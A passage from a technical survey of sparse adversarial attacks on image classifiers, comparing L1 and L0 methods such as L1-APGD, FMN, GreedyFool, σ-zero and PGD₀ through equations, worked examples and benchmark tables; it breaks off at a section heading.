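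With 100 iterations and a budget of 12, L1-APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than SLIDE on eleven of the twelve networks, by 1.4 to 11.7 points. None of the five SLIDE settings beat it on any of those eleven. The exception was a network whose defence makes the gradients misleading, where a black-box attack that uses no gradients did better than both. L1-APGD differs from SLIDE in its projection, its choice of values, its step size and its temporarily larger budget, so these comparisons do not show how much each change contributes.

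Changing a fixed number of values per step also caused problems when Croce and Hein used SLIDE for adversarial training. The network stayed robust to SLIDE, but partway through training its accuracy under L1-APGD fell almost to zero. Training with L1-APGD instead avoided the collapse and gave a robust accuracy of about 60%. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) attributes such failures under L1 to overfitting to sparse perturbations. It adds that a group of attacks including L1-APGD finds perturbations, spread over many values, that SLIDE misses.

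### Changing the budget itself

A minimum-norm attack has no fixed budget to divide. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, proposed FMN, which alternates between adjusting a temporary budget and improving the perturbation within it. Until the attack first succeeds, FMN sets the temporary budget to the current size of the perturbation plus the distance at which a linear classifier would change its answer:

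$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{m(x+\delta)}{\|g\|_q}$$

After the first success, FMN lowers the budget by a small fraction whenever the current perturbation succeeds and raises it by a small fraction whenever it fails. With a fraction of 5%, a success at 2 would lower the budget to 1.9, and a failure at 1.9 would raise it to 1.995. The fraction shrinks over the attack, so the budget settles near the smallest value at which the attack can still succeed. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a version that starts with an infinite budget, so the attack can search without a limit at first.

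At each step, FMN follows the whole gradient, scaled to a fixed length, rather than choosing a number of values to change. Under L1, the soft threshold alone determines which points return to zero. In the earlier example, lowering the budget from 2 to 1.7 would turn (1.27, 0.67, 0.07, 0) into about (1.15, 0.55, 0, 0), dropping the third point, which contributed little to the total. An earlier attack, DDN, rescaled the perturbation to the temporary budget instead. Pintor and colleagues argue that rescaling suits L2 but makes it harder to search for sparse perturbations.

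FMN projects first and then clips to the pixel range, which leaves part of an L1 budget unused. This probably matters less for FMN than for a fixed-budget attack, because FMN can raise its temporary budget after a failure and reports the size of the perturbation it actually used.

### Guiding the division with an importance map

None of these attacks has an explicit rule for which points should receive the budget. Shirian and Vadaei add one by rewarding changes to important pixels. Their attack keeps to the average budget $b$ = 4/255, the caps $E_i$ and the pixel range defined in the previous section. They draw the caps at random from a normal distribution with mean 12/255 and standard deviation 2/255, truncated to between about 6/255 and 18/255. The three colour values of a pixel share a cap, which does not depend on the pixel's importance.

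The importance map starts from the gradient scores described in the previous section. Shirian and Vadaei cut off the largest 0.5% of these scores, so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate, and rescale the map until its mean is 1, with every value between 0.05 and 8. The map stays fixed during the attack. If $M_i$ is its value at point $i$, the reward is

$$R(\delta) = \frac{1}{Db} \sum_i (M_i - 1) \sqrt{\delta_i^2 + \rho^2}$$

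Here $Db$ is the total budget. The square root is a smooth approximation of $|\delta_i|$, with $\rho$ equal to a quarter of an 8-bit step. The attack maximizes the classification loss plus $\lambda R$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance.

If four points have gradients of size 4, 3, 1 and 0.5, dividing by their mean gives $M$ = (1.88, 1.41, 0.47, 0.24), so $M - 1$ = (0.88, 0.41, −0.53, −0.76). When all four points change equally, the reward is almost exactly zero, however large the changes are. Shifting some of the change from the fourth point to the first raises the reward. Unimportant points can still change under this reward, and the cap on important points stays the same.

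At each step, the attack moves every value by the same amount, which is on the scale of 2/255 and shrinks over time. It averages the combined gradient of the loss and the reward with the gradients from earlier steps, then uses only the sign of the result. The reward can therefore change a step only where it outweighs the loss. At an unimportant point where the loss gradient is weak, the reward reverses the step and shrinks the existing change, which frees budget. At an important point, it pushes the existing change further from zero.

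These sign steps also help explain why the reward uses $M_i - 1$ instead of $M_i$. When the perturbation uses its whole budget, the two versions differ only by a constant, so they rank perturbations the same way. With ordinary gradient steps, the uncentred version would add the same extra amount to every existing change, and the soft threshold would mostly remove it. With sign steps, these effects no longer balance, and the uncentred reward pushes all changes away from zero, including those at unimportant points. Since the attack starts from a random perturbation, the uncentred reward can also keep changes that started in the wrong direction.

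### Results with and without guidance

Shirian and Vadaei tested the guided attack on ten combinations of dataset and adversarially trained network. They compared it with three gradient attacks under the same budget and caps. Two were versions of APGD with different losses, and the third, PMA, uses the gap between class probabilities. Each attack ran once per image, for 50 steps. The table compares the guided attack with the best of the three for each combination.

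| Dataset | Network | Best baseline, success | Guided attack, success | Gain in points | Guided attack, share of change in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 | 10.28% | 17.98% | 7.70 | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 12.80% | 20.25% | 7.45 | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | XCiT-S12 | 17.03% | 22.52% | 5.49 | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 28.44% | 35.41% | 6.97 | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-S12 | 30.83% | 33.35% | 2.52 | 22.8% |
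| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 25.38% | 32.53% | 7.15 | 26.2% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 27.00% | 42.90% | 15.90 | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | Robust CNN | 37.20% | 54.90% | 17.70 | 20.8% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 34.10% | 44.00% | 9.90 | 19.4% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 28.20% | 36.00% | 7.80 | 19.2% |

The last column gives the share of the total change that the guided attack put on the 10% of pixels with the highest importance. For the baselines, this share was between 10.6% and 11.3%, close to the 10% that an even spread would give. The guided attack used no more of the total budget than the baselines did. However, its share does not predict the gain, since the share was highest on CIFAR-10 and the largest gains came on ImageNet.

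To find out what caused the improvement, Shirian and Vadaei ran the attack with altered maps on one network per dataset, using 1,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 500 for ImageNet.

| Map | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-100 success | ImageNet success | Share in the top 10%, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% | 10.7% |
| Uncentred | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 10.3% |
| Random | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 13.7% |
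| Inverted | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Smoothed | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 24.7% |
| Full method | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% | 29.1% |

A random map, which contains no information about the network, still produced 31% to 43% of the full improvement. On CIFAR-10, even a map that favoured the least important pixels did about as well as a random one. Some of the benefit therefore comes simply from dividing the budget unevenly, at least for an attack that otherwise spreads it almost evenly. The rest depends on knowing which pixels matter. The uncentred reward was worse than no reward on all three datasets.

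Guidance raised the success rate with each of four losses on all three datasets, so the improvement did not depend on the particular loss. The extra computation needed for the map did not explain the improvement either, because replacing one of the 50 steps with that computation left the success rates unchanged.

Stronger guidance did not always help. On CIFAR-10, success rose from 10.2% without guidance to 20.6% at $\lambda$ = 0.35, then fell to 14.7% at $\lambda$ = 1, even though the share of change on the most important pixels kept rising, from 28.2% to 30.2%. On ImageNet, success peaked at 43.0% at $\lambda$ = 0.75. Shirian and Vadaei had already chosen $\lambda$ = 0.2 on 100 separate images, and they kept it although it reached only 36.8%. When the reward dominates, the attack follows a map of the original image more than the current gradient, which shows which changes would still lower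 the margin.

### How strong the guided attack is

The baselines are easy to improve on because they spread their change almost evenly. Without guidance, Shirian and Vadaei's own attack also put only 10.7% of its change on the top 10% of pixels on CIFAR-10. Sign steps move every value by the same amount, and the soft threshold shrinks every value by the same amount, so large differences between points develop slowly. An attack designed for L1 is a better test, and the paper's appendix compares the guided attack with versions of L1-APGD and FMN adapted to the same caps.

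| Dataset and network | Best baseline | Guided attack | Adapted FMN | Adapted L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 10.28% | 17.98% | 22.88% | 32.55% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 25.38% | 32.53% | 43.23% | 49.19% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 28.20% | 36.00% | 16.50% | 69.00% |

L1-APGD was far stronger than the guided attack in all three cases. Guidance closed only 19% to 35% of the gap between the best baseline and L1-APGD. FMN also beat the guided attack on both CIFAR datasets, but not on ImageNet.

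The same appendix includes results without caps. On the CIFAR-10 network, L1-APGD succeeded on 84.0% of the images with a total budget of 12. The guided attack succeeded on 18.0% with an average budget of 4/255, or a total of about 48. A perfect attack would do at least as well with the larger budget, so the guided attack must have missed most of the successful perturbations available to it. Shirian and Vadaei warn against using these results to estimate the effect of the caps, because the budgets also differ. They claim only that guidance improves the attacks they matched it with, not that their method is the strongest L1 attack. It remains open whether the reward would help L1-APGD, which already concentrates its steps on points with large gradients.

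The guided attack also distorted images more, although its average change was no larger. On CIFAR-10, its largest change to a single value averaged 16.8/255, compared with 10.8/255 to 11.9/255 for the baselines. Shirian and Vadaei used three measures meant to approximate human judgement, and the guided attack's images scored as less similar to the originals on all three, for every dataset. On ImageNet, LPIPS, which compares images by their features inside a neural network, rose from about 0.042 to 0.051. On CIFAR-10, SSIM, which compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images, fell from between 0.980 and 0.982 to 0.955. The pattern was the same when they compared only images on which both attacks had succeeded. The higher success rate therefore came with more distortion, which the L1 total alone does not show.

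### Learning a mask and a perturbation together

Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, let the attack learn which values to change while it learns how to change them. Their attack replaces $\delta$ with the product of a perturbation $p$ and a mask $s$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1:

$$x + s \odot p, \qquad \sum_i s_i \le k, \qquad |p_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The limit on the mask stands in for an L0 budget of $k$ colour values, and $\varepsilon$ is a per-point cap.

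SAIF uses the Frank-Wolfe method. At each step it finds the best mask and the best perturbation for the linear approximation at the current input. The best mask has a 1 at the $k$ values that would help the attack most and a 0 elsewhere, and the best perturbation moves every value to its cap in the direction that helps the attack. SAIF then moves the current mask and perturbation part of the way towards these. An average of two allowed masks is also allowed, so the result stays within the limits without projection. If a step doesn't improve the attack, SAIF tries a smaller one.

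This takes budget from points the gradient no longer favours, in proportion to how much each one has. Suppose $k$ = 2, the current mask is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the gradient now favours the first and third points. Moving a quarter of the way to (1, 0, 1, 0) gives (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0). The second point loses a quarter of its mask value, and would lose a quarter of the remainder in another identical step. Repeating the step only brings the value closer to zero, whereas the soft threshold can remove a small change in one step.

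The gradient for a mask entry equals $p_i$ times the gradient of the loss at that value, so, like the drop score, it measures what the proposed change would contribute. SAIF recomputes this gradient at every step, while Shirian and Vadaei use a fixed map.

Imtiaz and colleagues tested SAIF on 5,000 ImageNet images, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target for each. On Inception-v3, which takes images with 268,203 colour values, SAIF succeeded on 84.0% of the images when it could change 200 values across their full range, compared with 18.2% for the best competing attack. Capping each change at 100 on the 0–255 scale reduced SAIF's success to 66.3%. With a cap of 10, it succeeded on only 14.3% of the images when it could change 1,000 values, and on 100% when it could change 5,000. With a lower cap, the attack therefore has to spread its change over many more values to achieve the same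 success.

Some of the comparisons look less reliable. The competing homotopy attack failed on every image at every setting on ResNet-50, the other network, but reached 100% success on Inception-v3 with 1,000 values at full range. The ResNet-50 failures look more like a fault in the run than a sign that the attack is weak.

Imtiaz and colleagues argue that projection keeps an attack close to the boundary of the allowed set and can make its solutions worse. The evidence is mixed, since Tramèr and Boneh found that SLIDE, which uses projection, outperformed an earlier Frank-Wolfe attack under an L1 budget. SAIF's ImageNet results come from networks without adversarial training, so its success rates are weak evidence of how it would compare with L1-APGD or the guided attack on adversarially trained ones. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* names Sparse-AutoAttack,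 a later combination of white-box and black-box methods, as the strongest attack with an L0 budget.

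## Adding pixels greedily and dropping those not needed

Under an L0 budget, an attack has to choose which pixels to change. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and about nine trillion sets of five, far too many to test. Finding the smallest set that works is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always finds it. Some attacks approximate it by starting from the original image and adding pixels to the perturbation. Others start by perturbing the whole image and then remove pixels from the perturbation.

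### JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack

The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), published in 2016, adds pixels. It tries to make the network choose a particular wrong class $t$. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FastJSMA*, give its score for pixel $i$ as

$$S_i = \left| \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \right| \cdot \left| \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

where $F_j$ is the network's output for class $j$. The score is zero if raising the pixel would lower the target class, or would raise the other classes taken together.

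Gao and colleagues define the outputs as probabilities, which add up to 1, so the other classes together lose exactly what the target class gains. The two factors are therefore always the same size, and the second adds information only when the attack uses the raw scores.

JSMA scores pixels in pairs, adding the two pixels' gradients before multiplying. With raw class scores, a pair can include a pixel that would not qualify alone. Suppose that, per unit of change, one pixel raises the target class's score by 3 and the other classes' total by 1, so the pixel scores zero. A second pixel raises the target by 1 and lowers the others by 4, for a score of 4. Together they raise the target by 4 and lower the others by 3, for a score of 12.

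JSMA scores the pairs of pixels in an image again at every step, which takes a lot of computation. A CIFAR-10 image has 523,776 pairs, and an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion.

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with a run of their L2 attack, which can change every pixel. It then resets the pixel with the lowest drop score to its original value, freezes it there, and runs the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails. Each run can redistribute the change among the remaining pixels to compensate for the one just frozen. However, frozen pixels stay frozen, and the attack has to solve a series of optimization problems for each image.

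### What FastJSMA changed

FastJSMA replaces the scoring of pixel pairs with two gradients of the loss, each taken towards an artificial output. In the first output, the original class is lower by 1 and one candidate class is higher by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of classes. In the second, the original class is lower by 1 and every other class is higher by 1. Each gradient gives a value for every pixel. FastJSMA divides each gradient by its average size, multiplies the first by $N$, and adds the two. It then changes one pixel at a time, skipping pixels whose combined value is too small.

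The attack tries several candidate classes and stops at the first that works. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, it tries 32.

Gao and colleagues compared it with JSMA and WJSMA, a version of JSMA that weights the gradients by the class probabilities. They used ordinary ResNet-18 networks and allowed each attack to change about 0.8% of the pixels on CIFAR or 0.4% on ImageNet. The table gives success rates and the time per image in milliseconds.

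| Dataset and pixel limit | Random pixels | JSMA | WJSMA | FastJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 pixels | 7.6% | 43.8% (11.8) | 51.6% (8.6) | 44.0% (0.3) |
| CIFAR-100, 8 pixels | 15.3% | 43.9% (61.2) | 49.8% (51.1) | 45.3% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, 196 pixels | 3.0% | out of memory | out of memory | 54.9% (7.9) |

FastJSMA matched JSMA in a small fraction of the time, but WJSMA succeeded more often on both CIFAR datasets. FastJSMA adds two gradients where JSMA multiplies them, so it ranks pixels differently. Both gradients helped. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 35.8% of the time with only the first gradient and 30.7% with only the second.

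JSMA and FastJSMA only ever add pixels. If an early choice turns out to be useless, it still counts towards the limit.

### GreedyFool: adding until success, then dropping

*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds pixels to the perturbation until the network misclassifies the input, then removes any that aren't needed to cause the error.

Each step of the first stage begins by computing the gradient of the margin at the current, partly changed image. Among the pixels not yet selected, the attack adds the $k$ with the largest gradients. (The full method also favours pixels where a learned map predicts that a change will be harder to see.) It then updates every selected pixel, old and new:

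$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\left( \delta + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \cdot \frac{g \odot s}{|g \odot s|} \right)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for selected pixels and 0 for the rest, $g$ is the gradient with its sign reversed as before, and $\varepsilon$ is the per-point cap. The denominator scales the step to a fixed size. Clipping keeps each change within the cap and each pixel value within the valid range.

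If the attack may change each pixel by 128 or more of the 255 brightness levels, it adds one pixel per step. With a lower cap, changing a pixel has less effect, so the attack adds one pixel in the first step, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. After 20 steps it has selected 210 pixels.

The second stage starts only after the attack has succeeded:

1. Among the changed pixels not yet marked as necessary, take the one with the smallest change and set it back to its original value.
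2. Rescale the remaining perturbation to a series of sizes, from one brightness level up to the cap, and test whether the network still errs at any of them.
3. If it does, keep the smallest successful version. If it doesn't, restore the pixel and mark it as necessary.
4. Stop when every remaining changed pixel carries the mark.

This stage needs no gradients, and the network can process all the rescaled versions in one batch.

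### An early choice that becomes redundant

Suppose two pixels lower the margin as follows, and all other pixels have smaller effects:

$$m = 0.5 - \min(0.4, \; \delta_1 + 0.6\,\delta_2) - 0.3\,\delta_2$$

Both pixels feed a part of the network that can lower the margin by at most 0.4, and the second pixel also has a separate effect. The first pixel starts at a brightness of 0.6, so it can rise by only 0.4. The second starts at 0. At the original image, the gradients are 1 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second, so GreedyFool selects the first. In this example, each step moves the selected pixel with the largest gradient by up to 0.5.

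| Step | Change to pixel 1 | Change to pixel 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Add pixel 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Add pixel 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Drop pixel 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Enlarge the rest | 0 | 0.6 | −0.04 |

After the second step, the attack succeeds with two pixels. Removing pixel 1 brings the margin back above zero, so a test without rescaling would have kept it. Raising pixel 2 to 0.6 makes the attack succeed again, so pixel 1 is no longer needed. Removing pixel 2 as well would restore the original image, so the attack marks it as necessary and stops.

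The add score would have chosen pixel 2 first (0.9 × 1 against 1 × 0.4), but GreedyFool ranks pixels by gradient alone.

### How many pixels GreedyFool saved

Dong and colleagues compared GreedyFool with SparseFool on 5,000 ImageNet images, using an Inception-v3 network without adversarial training. SparseFool is an earlier attack that replaces the L0 problem with an L1 problem. It takes its direction from another attack and changes each selected pixel only once, assuming that the pixels' effects add up. Both attacks eventually succeeded on every image, so the table gives the number of pixels each needed.

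| Largest change, in brightness levels | GreedyFool, median | GreedyFool, mean | SparseFool, median | SparseFool, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 (full range) | 27 | 62 | 80.5 | 148 |
| 100 | 41 | 89 | 94 | 172 |
| 10 | 222.5 | 552 | 615 | 1,062 |

Twenty-seven pixels are 0.03% of the image's 89,401. On CIFAR-10, with the full range, GreedyFool needed a median of 4 pixels, compared with 13 for both SparseFool and JSMA.

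PGD₀, a gradient attack that projects its perturbation onto a preset number of pixels, came much closer to GreedyFool than SparseFool did. When the attacks could change at most 50 pixels per ImageNet image, GreedyFool succeeded on 67.2% of the images, PGD₀ on 61.1% and SparseFool on 38.1%. With 200 pixels, GreedyFool and PGD₀ were two percentage points apart. GreedyFool had a larger advantage when the attack had to produce a particular wrong class. With 1,000 pixels, it succeeded on 84.9% of the images, compared with 64.2% for PGD₀.

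Dong and colleagues also measured what the dropping stage adds, using the cap of 10 levels. Without the visibility map, dropping reduced the median number of pixels from 188 to 161 (14%) and the mean from 537 to 427 (21%). With the map, the median fell from 243.5 to 222.5. The first stage alone needed less than a third as many pixels as SparseFool.

The larger saving in the mean suggests that dropping helps most on difficult images. On those images, the later steps use the same gradient to add dozens of pixels at once, without checking whether one makes another redundant. Dong and colleagues did not report the same test for the full range, where the attack adds one pixel at a time and may have less to remove.

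Varying the size of the change from pixel to pixel mattered more than the dropping stage. When Dong and colleagues changed all selected pixels by equal amounts, following only the sign of the gradient, the first stage needed a mean of 1,149 pixels instead of 537. Equal changes work well when an attack alters a whole image, but when it alters only a few pixels, they put too much of the perturbation on the less useful pixels.

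GreedyFool tries removing the smallest changes first, on the assumption that they contribute least. A small change to a very influential pixel can matter more than a large change elsewhere, so the drop score might give a better order. A poor order can affect which pixels remain at the end, but it cannot make the attack fail, because GreedyFool tests each removal before accepting it.

Dropping also removes pixels that can help the attack succeed on other networks. Dong and colleagues skipped the dropping stage and kept adding pixels after the first success when they attacked networks whose gradients they did not use. Raising the median number of changed pixels from 32 to 97 increased the success rate from 17.0% to 32.3% on one network and from 23.3% to 48.0% on another.

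### σ-zero: dropping values throughout the search

GreedyFool waits for a success before it removes anything. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, remove small changes at every step instead. Their attack counts single colour values, and it replaces the count with a smooth function that has a gradient:

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A change of 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, close to the 1 it adds to the true count. A change of 0.03 adds 0.47, and one of 0.01 adds 0.09. The gradient of the sum is about 280 times as large for a change of 0.02 as for one of 0.3, so minimizing the sum pushes small changes towards zero and barely affects large ones. An L1 penalty would push both towards zero equally.

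The attack minimizes this sum, divided by the number of values in the image, plus a loss. The loss equals the margin plus 1 while the network classifies the image correctly, and zero once the network misclassifies it. Before the attack succeeds, the loss dominates, so the attack lowers the margin. After a success, only the sum remains, so the attack shrinks the perturbation until the network classifies the image correctly again or the attack finds nothing more to remove. σ-zero doesn't need a starting image that the network already misclassifies, and it returns the successful perturbation with the fewest changed values.

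A smooth count alone leaves many tiny nonzero changes. After each gradient step, σ-zero therefore sets every change smaller than a threshold $\tau$ to zero. With $\tau$ = 0.3, the perturbation (0.9, 0.5, 0.31, 0.2) becomes (0.9, 0.5, 0.31, 0). The soft threshold used for L1 budgets would also subtract 0.3 from the surviving changes, leaving (0.6, 0.2, 0.01, 0). σ-zero keeps them at full size because large and small changes count equally toward an L0 budget.

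The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises slightly after each step if the network misclassifies the image and falls slightly if the network classifies it correctly. The step size starts at 1, the whole brightness range. It shrinks during the attack, and the adjustments to the threshold shrink with it.

A value that the attack has set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step moves it by more than the threshold. This is easy early on, when the steps are large. Once the step size falls below the threshold, a value at zero stays there, and the attack can only keep or shrink its current set of nonzero values.

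### How much each part of σ-zero contributes

Cinà and colleagues tested the attack with parts removed on two CIFAR-10 networks trained against L1 perturbations. The complete attack changed a median of 32 values per image on one network and 20 on the other. Without the threshold, it changed more than 3,000 of the 3,072 values on both.

Their results give little support for the adaptive threshold in the normal setup, although they describe every component as essential. When they kept the threshold fixed and still scaled each gradient to a standard size, the medians were 32 and 21. Adapting the threshold made a large difference only without that scaling, reducing the medians from 505 to 65 and from 144 to 46. All the variants kept the smooth count, so the test doesn't show whether a simpler penalty combined with the threshold would have done as well.

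The next table compares the median number of colour values changed by σ-zero and three other attacks. FMN is the L0 version of the moving-budget attack described earlier. BB starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves along the boundary between classes towards the original.

| Dataset and network | SparseFool | FMN | BB | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity | 3,072 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
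| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 | 3,072 | 52 | 34 | 32 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, no defence | not tested | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12, trained against L-infinity | not tested | 58 | 31 | 23 |

BB came close on the L1-trained network, but on ImageNet it took about three minutes or more per image, while σ-zero took one to six seconds. In the median CIFAR-10 case, SparseFool changed every value, far more than the 13 pixels it changed on the undefended network that Dong and colleagues used. Its median on another L1-trained network was 69, so its performance depends heavily on the classifier.

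These medians count colour values, so they are not directly comparable with GreedyFool's pixel counts. Eleven changed values can lie in as few as four pixels, and 27 changed pixels can contain up to 81 changed values.

σ-zero did not win every comparison with a fixed limit. On the second L1-trained network, an attack called Sparse-PGD succeeded on 84.6% of the images with 50 values, against 82.7% for σ-zero. According to Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero also clearly outperformed the other L0 attacks in AttackBench, although several people worked on both the attack and the benchmark.

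### GreedyPixel: testing pixels in a fixed order

*GreedyPixel* is mainly a black-box attack. It ranks the pixels by the gradients of a substitute network and visits them in that order. At each pixel, it tries all eight ways of moving the three colour values up or down by the full cap. It keeps the best one if it lowers the attacked network's margin, and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged. The attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

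Because every trial uses the real network, a poor substitute can waste queries but cannot make the margin worse. Its ranking matters most when the attack can't reach every pixel. On CIFAR-10, with a cap of 4/255, the attack succeeded on every image, after an average of 1,997 queries with a substitute's ranking and 2,220 with a random order. On ImageNet, with a limit of 20,000 queries, the attack can reach only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels. The success rate was 54.9% with a random order, 60.0% with the best substitute and 86.1% with the attacked network's own gradients.

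After the last pixel, GreedyPixel can start again from the first and correct the direction of earlier changes. It cannot restore a pixel's original colour, because the eight options do not include it. A pixel that helped early therefore stays changed even if later changes make its change redundant. In the two-pixel example, GreedyPixel would change pixel 1, then pixel 2, and leave both changed.

The paper claims that after one full pass, changing any single pixel can't lower the loss further. This is certain only if the pass changed nothing, since changing a later pixel can alter the best choice for an earlier one. Repeated passes don't guarantee a good solution either. If two pixels help only when both change, the attack rejects each of them on every pass.

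The attack can also recompute the ranking after every $N$ pixels and start again from the top. The table shows results from a CIFAR-10 test that compares this with restarting at about the same intervals but keeping the original order, which limits the attack to the same pixels each time.

| Pixels before each restart | Own gradients, original order | Own gradients, new order | Substitute, original order | Substitute, new order |
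|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 100 | 50.3% | 97.4% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| about 300 | 90.3% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 91.6% |
| about 500 | 98.6% | 100% | 97.6% | 98.8% |

Recomputing the order every 100 pixels nearly doubled the success rate when the attack used the network's own gradients. It helped much less when the gradients came from a substitute network, probably because those gradients reflect less accurately how the first 100 changes affected the target. Without any restarts, the attack reached 100% in both cases, since it could then try every pixel. Restarts reduce the visible change but also lower the success rate somewhat.

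### ATOS: counting groups instead of single points

Separate pixels are not always the right unit. An attack may need to treat a pixel's three colour values as one change, or to gather its changes in a few regions so that researchers can see which parts of an image the network relies on. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, propose an attack called ATOS that uses one smooth count for all of these cases:

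$$\sum_{\text{groups } b} \left( 1 - \exp\left( -\frac{\sum_{i \in b} \delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2} \right) \right)$$

When $\sigma$ is small, a group adds almost 1 to the sum as soon as any of its members changes noticeably. If each group contains one colour value, the sum is another smooth version of the L0 count. If each group contains the three values of a pixel, then once one value has changed noticeably, changing the other two adds almost nothing.

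The groups can also overlap. If each neighbouring pair in a row of pixels forms a group, changing two pixels that lie apart affects four groups, while changing two adjacent pixels affects only three, because they share one. The sum is therefore lower when the changes are adjacent, and the attack can find the position and shape of a region without a fixed grid.

The gradient of this sum pulls a small change towards zero only if the groups around it contain no large change. ATOS can therefore remove a weak change that is isolated but keep an equally weak one next to a strong change, whereas σ-zero's count would treat both weak changes alike. A second penalty in ATOS mainly shrinks the largest changes, so the attacker does not have to set a cap or a number of pixels in advance, but still has to choose how heavily to weight each penalty against the classification loss.

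Heshmati and colleagues report that ATOS succeeded on every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image they tested, with sparser and more coherent perturbations than competing attacks. The success rate alone is weak evidence because ATOS has no fixed limit on the number of changes. Most of the attacks that Cinà and colleagues tested also reached or came close to 100% when they could change as many values as they needed.

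### What each attack can undo

The attacks differ in when they can withdraw a change, and in whether a point that they have dropped can be used again.

| Attack | When a changed point can return to its original value | Whether it can change again later |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA, FastJSMA | Never | Does not apply |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | After each successful L2 run | No |
| GreedyFool | Only after the first success | No |
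| GreedyPixel | Never, but the change can reverse direction | Does not apply |
| σ-zero | At every step | Yes, while steps are larger than the threshold |
| ATOS | Throughout the search, as the penalties shrink it | Yes |

These differences matter most when the number of changed pixels is strictly limited. Suppose the attacker in the two-pixel example may change only one pixel. GreedyFool's first stage selects pixel 1 and reaches a margin of 0.10. If the attack has to stop there, it fails before the second stage begins, even though changing pixel 2 alone would have succeeded. If the limit applies only to the final result, GreedyFool can change both pixels, succeed, and then drop pixel 1.

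That works only if adding more pixels eventually leads to success. On a robust network with a low per-point cap, the first stage may run out of steps before the network misclassifies the input, leaving no successful attack to drop pixels from. σ-zero can replace a poor early choice before it has succeeded, but does so indirectly, through the sizes of the changes. A change that the attack needs may fall below the threshold before the changes it depends on have grown, and near the end of the search it cannot come back.

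## Exchanging pixels while their number stays fixed

Once an attack that may change exactly $k$ pixels has changed $k$ of them, it can try a new pixel only by restoring a changed one to its original colour. In the two-pixel example above, restoring pixel 1 and fully changing pixel 2 lowers the margin from 0.10 to −0.20.

A real image has far more possible exchanges than an attack can test. With $k$ = 20 on CIFAR-10, there are 20 × 1,004 = 20,080 ways to exchange one pixel. With $k$ = 50 on ImageNet, there are about 2.5 million, before counting the colours the new pixel could take. An attack therefore needs a way to propose exchanges and a rule for accepting them, and the attacks below differ in both.

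### PGD₀: keeping the largest changes

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, adapted projected gradient descent to an L0 budget. Each step of their attack, PGD₀, moves all the pixels along the gradient. The projection then clips every pixel to its valid range and restores all but $k$ of them. It keeps the pixels with the largest values of

$$\phi_i = \|y_i - x_i\|_2^2 - \|y_i - z_i\|_2^2$$

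where $x_i$ is the original colour, $y_i$ the colour after the step and $z_i$ the clipped colour. For a pixel that stays within range, $\phi_i$ is simply the squared size of its change. Suppose one grey pixel has gone from 0.5 to 0.9 and another from 0.9 to 1.5. The first has $\phi$ = 0.16. The attack has to clip the other to 1, so its $\phi$ is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, and it loses its place to the first if only one can stay.

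This rule makes it hard for new pixels to enter the support. A pixel outside it starts each step from its original colour, while the pixels inside have built up their changes over many steps. If the smallest change inside is 0.5 and each step moves an outside pixel by 0.2, the projection resets that pixel's change to zero every time. Larger steps help, but they take the attack further from the input at which it computed the gradient.

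PGD₀ is fast, but its results on large images were modest. With a budget of 100 pixels on a nine-class version of ImageNet, it succeeded on 39.3% of the images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch, a black-box attack from the same paper. CornerSearch sets each pixel to each of the eight extreme colours in turn, ranks these single changes by their actual effect, and tests random combinations of the best ones. On ImageNet, testing the single changes alone takes more than 400,000 queries.

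### Sparse-PGD: a ranking that builds up over time

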